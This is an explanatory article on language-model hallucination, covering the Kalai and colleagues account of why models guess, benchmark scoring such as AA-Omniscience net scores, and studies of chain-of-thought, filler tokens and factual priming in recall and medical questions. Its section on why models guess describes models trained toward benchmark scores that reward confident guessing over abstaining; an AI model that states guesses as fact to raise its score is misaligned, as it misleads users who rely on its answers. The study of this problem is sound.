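# Reducing hallucination in language models with chain-of-thought, system prompts and internal model states

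## What is a hallucination, and where can one intervene?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by predicting what should come next, one small piece at a time. This procedure produces both true and false sentences, and the false ones read just as smoothly. A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong. Asked for his birthday, it gave three different dates, also all wrong.

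The chatbot could have replied "I don't know". This is called abstention, and it is the only honest response to a question the model cannot answer. A developer can try to get fewer false answers from an existing model by having it reason in writing before it answers, by placing standing instructions before the conversation, or by reading its internal activity for signs that an answer is unreliable.

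The word "hallucination" covers two kinds of failure that need different checks. The first is a false claim about the world, such as a wrong birthday, whatever text the model was given. The second is a departure from a supplied text, such as a contract summary that includes a clause the contract lacks. Researchers often call the first a failure of factuality and the second a failure of faithfulness. Either can occur without the other. A summary that repeats a wrong figure from a company report is faithful but false, and silently correcting the figure would make the summary true but no longer faithful to the report.

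A grader needs a reference answer from outside the conversation to catch an error about the world, but needs only the text itself to catch a departure from that text. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of AI agents on legal work listed alongside Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, graders compare each piece of work with the task's source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. Errors about the world show up most clearly in closed-book questions, which a model must answer without search or supplied documents. The model can then use only its parametric knowledge, meaning the facts stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

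### One question on its way through a model

Suppose someone types "On what date was Adam Tauman Kalai born?" into a chatbot. The question is preceded by a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer or operator that the user usually never sees. The system prompt may be little more than "You are a helpful assistant", or it may run to many pages. The model receives the system prompt and the question as one continuous text, with markers that show where each part begins.

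Software then cuts this text into tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. An unusual name like Tauman will probably break into several. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recomputes every token's list, drawing on the lists of the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. By the upper layers, the hidden state at the end of the question can reflect that the answer should be a date, whose date it is, and whatever is stored in the weights about that name.

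The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token. Nothing in this loop checks the date against a record. If almost all the probability is on one date, the model prints that date, but it can print a date in the same form of sentence even if the probability is spread thinly over all 365. One chatbot can therefore give three birthdays for one person. A reader can't see this spread from a single answer, although it is present in the model's probabilities.

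Before answering, many models reason step by step in text called a chain-of-thought. The model generates these tokens in the same loop as any others, then computes its answer from text that includes them. A reasoning model is one that its developer has trained to write a long chain-of-thought first. Users can switch off the chain-of-thought in some models, so one can test the same model with and without it.

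The three interventions act at different points in the process that produces an answer. A system prompt changes the text that precedes the question without changing the model's weights, and anyone who builds a product on a model can rewrite it in minutes. Chain-of-thought adds text between the question and the answer for the answer to draw on. The third intervention works with internal states, which are the numbers computed inside the model's layers. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from these states whether an answer is wrong, and it reads them without changing them. Steering changes them while the model runs to change the output. Both require access to the internal states, which the company that runs a model has and outsiders have only for models with downloadable weights.

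Other remedies include connecting a model to a search engine, which gives it access to outside information, and training it further, which changes its weights. Neither shows how far one can reduce hallucination using the model as it stands.

### Why models guess

In November 2025, researchers mostly from OpenAI asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* paper that opens with this example, traces such answers to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text, and to how developers score the finished model.

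An obvious suspicion is that models repeat falsehoods from their training text. They do, but the argument about pretraining assumes that the text contains no falsehoods at all, and errors still follow. It works by linking two tasks, producing valid statements and recognizing them. Take all plausible texts and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now build a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as they occur in training, and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can sit this test, because it assigns a probability to every text: count a text as "valid" if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as "invalid" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

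error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures a mismatch between the model and its training text, of which more below.

The proof considers two ways a model can fail the test. First, it may accept a false text because it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. The test presents that text with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model generates it at least twice as often as the test presents it. Second, the model may reject true texts because it gives them too little probability. If a tenth of real text falls below the cut-off, a model calibrated to its training text also puts about a tenth of its own output there. The true texts below the cut-off each have a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, which is very little, and the rest of that tenth must be false.

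A birthday absent from the training data is a simple example of the bound. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates gives the true date the same probability as any other. That probability is always below the cut-off, so the model fails on the valid half of the test and has an error rate of 50%. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The bound is therefore 100% − 2/364, or about 99.5%, and a blind guess is actually wrong 99.7% of the time.

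δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of real text that does. Kalai and colleagues call a small gap a weak form of calibration. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because if the shares differed, scaling the probabilities up or down would make the model a better predictor. A model that answers everything with "I don't know" never hallucinates, but its δ is large because real text is full of stated dates. The theorem therefore concerns models fresh from pretraining, and later training can avoid its conclusion by making the model imitate its training text less closely. OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain.

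Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on how often a pretrained model will get arbitrary facts wrong, meaning facts that no pattern predicts. The bound is based on the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is because the share of facts that appear once indicates how many are missing from the data, not because models forget what they have read only once. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who found that in any large sample, the share of items that occur once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be entirely new. If a fifth of the birthday mentions concern people whose birthday comes up only once, then about a fifth of future mentions will concern people whose birthday is not in the training data. The model has no information about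 those birthdays, but it has learned from its training text to state a date.

The 20% is rounded. The full theorem subtracts three terms from it: δ; a term for the number of wrong alternatives (2/364 for birthdays); and a term that shrinks as the number N of training examples grows, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. If δ is zero, the guaranteed floor is about 19% with a billion examples but only about 8% with a million. The floor is close to the best a calibrated model can do in this setting, because the paper also gives a method that comes near it.

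The bound fits the observation that models seldom get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear over and over in training text. It does not explain fabricated references, a well-known kind of hallucination, because references to books and articles also tend to appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from a limitation of the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They put mistakes in counting the letters of a word in the same class, because a model handles tokens and not letters. Reasoning cannot derive a birthday that left no trace in the weights, so abstention is the only remedy there, whereas a model that miscounts letters might do better if it first writes the word out letter by letter.

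After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist because of how models are scored. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Guessing a birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Under this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is. Of ten evaluations that feature on influential leaderboards, the researchers found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. The credit is small, and WildBench's instructions to graders may place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

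OpenAI's published figures for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show the effect. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model has slightly higher accuracy even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero only when p exceeds L/(1 + L), so the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is one point, 75% if it is three, and 90% if it is nine. Such penalties are an old idea from school exams. Kalai and colleagues add the idea of stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric and tested on four models.

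This half of the argument is somewhat weaker than the first. It establishes how a model optimized for high scores would behave, and developers are unlikely to ignore the scores the public uses to rank them. But the paper does not measure how much of any model's guessing comes from this pressure, and OpenAI itself acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

### Counting right, wrong and withheld answers

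A benchmark that does charge for wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, among them law, health and software engineering. Models answer without tools, so the questions are closed-book. The benchmark reports three figures, and each answers a different question:

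- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is, in general, the share of false answers, but each benchmark chooses what to divide by. AA-Omniscience divides wrong answers by all answers that are not fully correct: wrong, partly right or withheld. It thus shows how often the model gives a false answer when it does not produce the right one.
- The net score is correct answers minus wrong answers, with abstentions counted as zero, as a percentage of all questions. It runs from −100 to 100.

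The choice of denominator can badly mislead a casual reader. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (Artificial Analysis, April 2026) reported that GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, had the best accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The 86% applies only to the 43 questions in every 100 that the model did not get right, so it gave false answers to about 37 questions in 100, not 86. The remaining 6 answers were partial or withheld. Its net score was therefore 57 − 37 = 20, which matches the score on the *AA-Omniscience* page from the same period.

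Claude Opus 4.7, at its highest setting, had a hallucination rate of 36% and a net score of 26, which together determine its accuracy. If it got *a* questions right out of 100, it got 0.36 × (100 − *a*) wrong, and the difference between the two must be 26. Solving for *a* gives about 46 right and 20 wrong. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* gives the unrounded rate as 36.18%, which leads to the same whole numbers.

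| Per 100 questions, version 1, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 57 | about 46 |
| Wrong | 37 | about 20 |
| Partial or withheld | 6 | about 34 |
| Hallucination rate | 86% | 36% |
| Net score | 20 | 26 |

Claude Opus 4.7 answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-5.5 but had a higher net score. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, GPT-5.5 leads by 11 points, and the two tie when a wrong answer loses about two thirds of what a right one earns. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which may be too harsh for trivia and is surely too lenient for drug doses.

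Artificial Analysis has since replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and fixed some that were ambiguous or had errors. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, and most models score lower on version 1.1 simply because the questions changed.

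In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led version 1.1 with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, so its net score implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Carbon's net score and 11% hallucination rate imply roughly 59 right and 5 wrong. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was outside the top three on net score. A low rate alone proves little, because a model that answers "I don't know" to every question has a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero.

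Progress is easier to judge within version 1. When Jackson and colleagues first ran it, only three models scored above zero, and the best reached 4.8. By April 2026 the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 33. All these scores should be treated with caution because a language model does the grading, and Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

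A method that flags doubtful answers needs the model's confidence to be informative, which none of the three figures measures. Calibration is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. Calibration does not measure hallucination because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model could get every question wrong, attach 0% confidence to each answer, and be perfectly calibrated. A model that attaches 50% confidence to every answer and gets half of them right is also calibrated, but its confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

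Researchers measure performance on that sorting task with AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the detector orders all correctly except the pair in which the wrong answer scores 0.4 and the right answer scores 0.5. Its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

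Because AUROC compares pairs, it doesn't depend on how rare wrong answers are, but the share of a detector's flags that are correct does. Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and also flags 10% of right ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 450, of which 400 are wrong. If only 50 are wrong, it flags 135, of which 95 are right.

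## Does reasoning step by step help a model recall facts?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large language models solve more problems in arithmetic, common sense and symbol manipulation if they write out intermediate steps before the answer. They got models to do this by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, a technique they called chain-of-thought prompting. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues soon found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could elicit such steps without any examples. Developers then began to train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to reason at length without being asked. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* that the evidence for reasoning models comes mainly from mathematics, coding and synthetic puzzles.

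Three studies from February and March 2026 found that reasoning step by step helps models answer single-hop questions, which need only one fact, such as "Who is the author of this novel?" The benefit is easier to explain in arithmetic. To multiply 47 by 36, a model can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and that 47 × 6 is 282, and then it only has to add two numbers that are already in the text. A multi-hop question, such as "In which city did the author of this novel grow up?", also has steps to write out because it needs several facts in a row. A single-hop question has no such parts, and the weights would seem either to hold the answer or not, whatever the model writes first.

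### The same model with reasoning on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, on two sets of 1,000 closed-book questions. One set was SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection from SimpleQA. The other came from EntityQuestions, which generates questions from templates. The researchers used four of these templates: which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a work, and who is married to whom. All four have so many possible answers that a lucky guess is unlikely.

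They sampled 100 answers per question in each mode and scored them with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of the 100 answers are right, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(100 − c, k) / C(100, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. A question with 5 right answers in 100 has a pass@1 of 5%, which is ordinary accuracy, and a pass@10 of about 42%.

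Pass@k can help distinguish between two explanations that ordinary accuracy can't separate. Reasoning might only make a model more likely to give an answer that it already gives fairly often. If the share of right answers to a question rises from 30% to 60%, pass@1 doubles, but pass@20 is close to 100% with or without reasoning, so the advantage disappears. Alternatively, reasoning might produce answers that the model would practically never give without it, in which case the advantage lasts as k grows. Earlier work on mathematics and code, which mostly compared models before and after training to reason, usually found gains at small k that vanished at large k. Gekhman and colleagues found that the advantage lasted for all three models on both sets of questions, and that it often grew with k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k.

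Hidden multi-hop questions do not explain the gain. In SimpleQA-Verified, 903 of the 1,000 questions are labeled single-hop. The researchers found no sign that reasoning helped more on questions labeled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning than on simple ones, and for Gemini-2.5-Pro they could not rule out that it gave no gain on the complex questions. This comparison is imprecise because there are few complex questions. Weaker models gained more from reasoning than stronger ones, measured by the average relative gain over k from 1 to 100, with more weight on larger k.

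Pass@k is a poor measure of hallucination because a model that gives 99 different wrong answers and one right one has a perfect pass@100, yet a user who asks once will almost certainly get a wrong answer. Reasoning also improved ordinary accuracy, though by less. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered 20.6% of SimpleQA-Verified correctly without reasoning and about 28% with it, and on EntityQuestions it went from 45.7% to about 57%. These are net gains, because reasoning also makes some right answers wrong, as *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found with Qwen3 models.

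*Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models with thinking switched off and found that they often still reasoned in the visible answer, especially when the question was open-ended rather than multiple-choice. Any comparison of thinking on and off may therefore include some reasoning in the "off" condition, and where it does, the measured benefit of thinking is probably too small.

### Extra computation and recalled facts

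One explanation for the gain is that reasoning gives the model more computation before it answers. Each token passes through the model's layers once, so a model that answers immediately does a fixed amount of computation before the first word of its answer. Every token it writes beforehand adds another pass, and the answer can use the hidden states from all of them, so even meaningless text could help.

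Gekhman and colleagues tested this on Gemini-2.5-Flash by replacing its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. The model answered more accurately after this filler than with reasoning off, scoring 0.262 rather than 0.206 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.554 rather than 0.457 on EntityQuestions. To check whether the model did better simply because it had more training in reasoning mode, the researchers also ran it in that mode with a single "Let me think." The long filler consistently did better than the short one.

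One of their questions was what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning on, although the reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search the model couldn't run. Filler of the same length also led to 2018, but a single "Let me think." did not.

On SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k improved as filler increased to about 2,000 tokens, then fell steadily at about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. Filler did not match real reasoning at any length. Earlier tests of filler, including one by Wei and colleagues in 2022, had found no effect. Models may learn to use spare tokens only when developers train them to reason.

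The content of the reasoning must therefore matter as well. The written reasoning, called a trace, listed candidate answers, described searches, and recalled facts about the topic, but rarely contained a derivation. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that recalling these facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, which they called factual priming. In the same way, thinking of a person's coworkers can bring back that person's forgotten name.

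To test it, they had a model extract the facts from each trace and remove statements that repeated the question or linked it to either the correct answer or the model's own answer. They then gave Gemini-2.5-Flash the remaining facts as extra context, with reasoning off. Since a list of facts also adds tokens, they ran a control that replaced the list with a sentence saying that the context contains no factual information, repeated to the same length.

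When asked for the tenth King of Nepal with reasoning off, the model incorrectly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed ten kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then removed the statement about the tenth king from that list and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. It again named Birendra. When given the meaningless text of equal length instead, it named the seventh king.

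On both question sets, the fact lists clearly outperformed the meaningless text and recovered most of the pass@k gain from full reasoning. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with a fact list in reasoning mode worked as well as the full trace and took far less computation. The filter kept facts that mention the answer in some other connection, so the lists could still leak it. When the researchers used a stricter filter that removed every fact containing the answer, the benefit shrank but did not disappear.

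How much each mechanism contributes depends on how many tries the model gets. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the gain to recalled facts, but they measure it by pass@k with up to 100 answers. With a single answer, filler alone raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with about 28% for full reasoning, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with about 57%. The comparison is rough because the full-reasoning figures exclude 25 questions from the first set and 39 from the second. Still, it suggests that, at least with this model, a user who asks once gets much of the benefit from the extra computation and relatively little from the content of the trace.

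### When a recalled fact is false

A model that recalls facts to prime itself can also invent them. Gekhman and colleagues took 100 reasoning traces per question from Gemini-2.5-Flash and had a model with web search check each fact separately. They reviewed 20 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them. They then excluded traces that had no facts or had facts the search could not settle, and divided the rest into clean traces, whose facts were all correct, and traces with at least one false fact.

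| Share of traces that ended in a right answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All stated facts correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one fact false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Some of this gap must come from the questions themselves. An obscure subject makes a model more likely to state false facts along the way and to get the answer wrong, even if neither error causes the other. The researchers therefore compared traces with and without false facts for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and dropped those on which both kinds were always right or always wrong. For each remaining question, they plotted the success rate of traces with false facts against that of clean traces. If false facts made no difference, the points would scatter around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

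If such a line starts near zero, a slope of 0.84 means that traces with a false fact succeed about 42% of the time on questions where clean traces succeed half the time. This penalty is much smaller than the one in the pooled figures, so the difficulty of the questions explains a good part of the raw gap. Even the smaller penalty may be somewhat overstated, because random error in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line, and a success rate based on as few as ten traces has plenty of random error. Comparing traces on the same question also doesn't show that the false fact causes the wrong answer, since a trace may have gone wrong before it stated the fact. An experiment that inserted false facts into otherwise identical traces would test this more directly.

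The finding suggests a way to choose among traces. Gekhman and colleagues calculated what accuracy would be if one sampled only from traces that state facts, or only from those whose facts are all correct. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy would rise from 27.9% to 30.2% with the first filter and 31.3% with the second. On EntityQuestions, it would rise from 56.9% to 58.4% and 59.8%. The second filter's gain of about three percentage points is modest for the effort of checking every fact with a search engine, which could be used to look up the answer itself. The researchers see the calculation as a reason to train models to prefer such traces, which would avoid a search for each new question.

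### Stored facts that a question fails to bring up

All this assumes that a model can hold a fact in its weights and still fail to state it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, set out to measure how often that happens. When a model answers wrongly, either its weights lack the fact (an empty shelf) or they contain it but the question does not retrieve it (a lost key). The researchers built a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected eight responses to every question from each of 13 models.

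One of the facts tested is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. To test whether a model has encoded this fact, the researchers turn thinking off and give it the Wikipedia passage up to the word "bassist". In one task the model continues the passage, and in the other it answers a direct question added to the passage. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either task are right. To test whether the model knows the fact, the researchers remove the passage and ask four questions. Two ask for the bassist, and two ask which band Paterson formed with the three former members of Friends Again. The fact counts as known only if more than half of the model's responses to each question are right.

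By this test, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26 to 34% of all facts without thinking and 11 to 12% with thinking. Smaller models had encoded fewer facts. Among Google's Gemma3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at one billion weights to 23% at 27 billion.

In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall without it, but under 20% of the facts that were not encoded. The gap would probably be smaller if thinking worked mainly by deduction or clever guessing. Thinking also helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for little-visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 points for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. When models could pick the answer from four options,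 they had no more trouble with reverse questions than with direct ones, which suggests that they had stored the connection but could not easily retrieve it in reverse.

Calderon and colleagues also measured how often models were right on nearly all eight responses. Thinking raised this figure in most of the models trained to reason. More varied answers cannot explain that gain, although they could explain a higher pass@k, since variety makes it more likely that one of several answers is right.

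The test for whether a fact is encoded is easier to pass than the test for whether it is known. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds once in the original context, but as not known if the model fails any of four questions. An encoded fact is therefore a "lost key" even when the model answers three of the four correctly, which widens the measured gap between storage and recall. Facts that fail the encoding test are presumably also harder in other ways, which might explain part of the difference in recovery. But that difference is large, roughly half versus under a fifth, and it fits the effect of fact lists in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

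Models are unusually likely to have stored facts from Wikipedia, because developers tend to include it in training data. The 95 to 98% figure would surely be lower for the birthdays of little-known people, and thinking would help less with recalling them.

### Can a prompt do what training does?

Many users know chain-of-thought as the advice to add "think step by step" to a question. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested this phrase on four models that already reason by default, using trivia questions from TriviaQA and real Google queries from Natural Questions. The phrase raised the share of correct answers by 0.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2 went from 90.8% to 91.5% on TriviaQA and from 57.0% to 58.1% on Natural Questions. On competition mathematics, GPT-5.2 did better with the phrase, but the other three models did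 slightly worse.

Taking reasoning away had a much larger effect. Ma and Hewitt forced three of the models to leave their reasoning blank, which lowered their scores by 6.9 points on average. On TriviaQA, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 60.1% to 45.2%, while a small model with 1.5 billion weights dropped only from 12.7% to 11.8%, probably because it had few stored facts to retrieve. An empty reasoning section may be unfamiliar input for a model that normally fills it, so part of the loss could come from the format rather than the missing reasoning.

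Ma and Hewitt take the 0.8 points as a sign that training on mathematics and code leaves room for better recall. They then trained GPT-OSS-20B further, rewarding it for correct answers on TriviaQA, and its TriviaQA score rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On SimpleQA, which it had not trained on, its score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The reasoning traces became slightly longer but not visibly more sensible, and in many of the newly correct cases the answer simply appeared earlier.

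Asking a model to reason step by step is a poor substitute for training it to reason. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two Qwen models of similar size, only one of which has a trained reasoning mode. They also tried RECITE, a method in which the model writes down relevant passages from memory before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of single-hop questions.

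| Model and questions | Direct answer | Step by step | Recite first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (prompted reasoning), TriviaQA | 51.6 | 51.2 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 28.7 | 28.3 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 18.0 | 17.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (trained reasoning), TriviaQA | 50.9 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 30.8 | 33.8 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 19.6 | 22.3 | 21.5 |

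Prompted reasoning did not improve Qwen2.5-7B's scores, but asking it to recite its stored knowledge raised them on all three datasets. We would expect this if the useful part of the text is the recalled facts rather than the reasoning steps themselves. The questions were not purely closed-book, since the researchers also gave the models up to ten related facts with the answer removed. The two models also differ in more than their reasoning mode.

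Calderon and colleagues found a similar split. A chain-of-thought prompt made Gemma3 models with at least 4 billion weights, which reason only on request, more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts but less likely to answer correctly consistently. The prompt seems mainly to have made their answers more varied. It modestly improved both measures for GPT-4.1, which also lacks trained reasoning, so training is probably not the only factor.

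### Direct and step-by-step answers in medicine

Results on medical exam questions are harder to interpret because many questions require both recalling a fact and drawing an inference from a patient's symptoms. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026) gave 7,663 multiple-choice questions, without any documents, to five related Google models from the Gemma-3 and MedGemma families. Gemma-3 is a general model, and MedGemma is a version of it with further medical training. The researchers asked for a direct answer, for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and for reasoning prolonged by repeated prompts to roughly 1,000 words.

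| Percentage correct | Direct | Step by step | At least about 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 59.9 | 61.7 | 80.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 55.3 | 58.4 | 66.8 |
| MedGemma 4B | 47.2 | 46.6 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 44.1 | 40.2 | 49.1 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 34.6 | 27.7 | 46.2 |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning made Gemma-3 27B more accurate and the two smaller Gemma-3 models less accurate, in each case by more than the 1.2-point margin of error. With long reasoning, all five models were more accurate than when they answered directly, MedGemma 27B by 20 points. A small model may lose accuracy with a short chain-of-thought and gain accuracy with a much longer one, which is evidence against a simple rule that small models cannot reason.

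The same researchers also used PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about the findings of medical papers. Without the paper's abstract, all five models scored lower step by step than directly. Gemma-3 27B, for example, scored 21.2% directly and 18.1% step by step. Random guessing among three options would score about 33%, so scores this low must reflect something besides missing knowledge, and the difference between the two methods is weak evidence. With the abstract supplied, MedGemma 27B scored 77.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning but only 70.1% when it had to reason for 1,000 words. Long reasoning thus hurt this model when the answer was in the supplied text, although it helped when the model had to rely on its weights.

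The way researchers extract a model's answer can make reasoning appear to affect accuracy. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, reported that step-by-step prompting lowered MedGemma 4B's accuracy from 47.6% to 41.9% on 4,183 exam questions. 750 right answers became wrong, and 512 wrong answers became right. But they cut every response off at 256 tokens and counted it as wrong if their software could not find a valid answer, which penalizes long reasoning. The same questions make up more than half of Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula's set, on which the same model lost only 0.6 points. There, a second language model judged the answers, so an unusual format lowered the score less. When Sadanandan and Behzadan skipped the written answer and took the option letter to which the model gave the highest probability, accuracy was 51.8%, higher than with any of their prompts.

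Broader surveys of medical tasks disagree on whether step-by-step reasoning helps or hurts. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) reports that chain-of-thought significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons across 11 models. In *CLEAR* (2026), it also made most of the 17 models tested more accurate on three sets of medical questions. But Wu and colleagues found that 82 of 95 models scored lower with step-by-step prompts on 87 tasks built from health records, case reports and online consultations. Even strong models scored slightly lower, with GPT-4o dropping by 3.5 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 2.1.

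The tasks probably explain much of this disagreement. Wu and colleagues mostly asked models to extract or classify information already in a clinical text, so there was little to recall, and a long trace gave the model more chances to depart from the text. The relative loss grew with the length of the reasoning and was smaller when the reasoning kept to medical concepts mentioned in the text. In the study of medical hallucinations, by contrast, physicians traced 64 to 72% of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than gaps in knowledge. Those tasks, like arithmetic, required getting steps right, so the results provide little evidence about whether reasoning helps a model retrieve a single fact.

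## When does reasoning make a model hallucinate more?

Reasoning helps many models recall facts on average, but it can still make many individual answers worse. It can replace a right answer with a wrong one, lead a model to answer when it should abstain, or make an answer longer, so that it contains more claims that could be false. A benchmark that counts only right answers would miss the last two problems.

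### When thinking overturns a right answer

*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* tested five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA with thinking off and on, and grouped the questions by whether each mode answered them correctly. The table shows each group as a percentage of all questions.

| Weights | Wrong in both | Wrong without, right with thinking | Right without, wrong with thinking | Right in both |
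|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 63.0 | 12.3 | 5.4 | 19.3 |
| 4 billion | 48.1 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 34.0 |
| 8 billion | 36.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 44.7 |
| 14 billion | 30.4 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 52.4 |
| 32 billion | 28.6 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 54.9 |

The 8-billion-parameter model answered 52.2% of questions correctly without thinking and 56.4% with it. Thinking corrected 11.7% of all answers but made another 7.5% wrong, so the model got wrong one in seven of the questions it had answered correctly without thinking. The smallest model did this for more than one in five, and the largest for one in ten.

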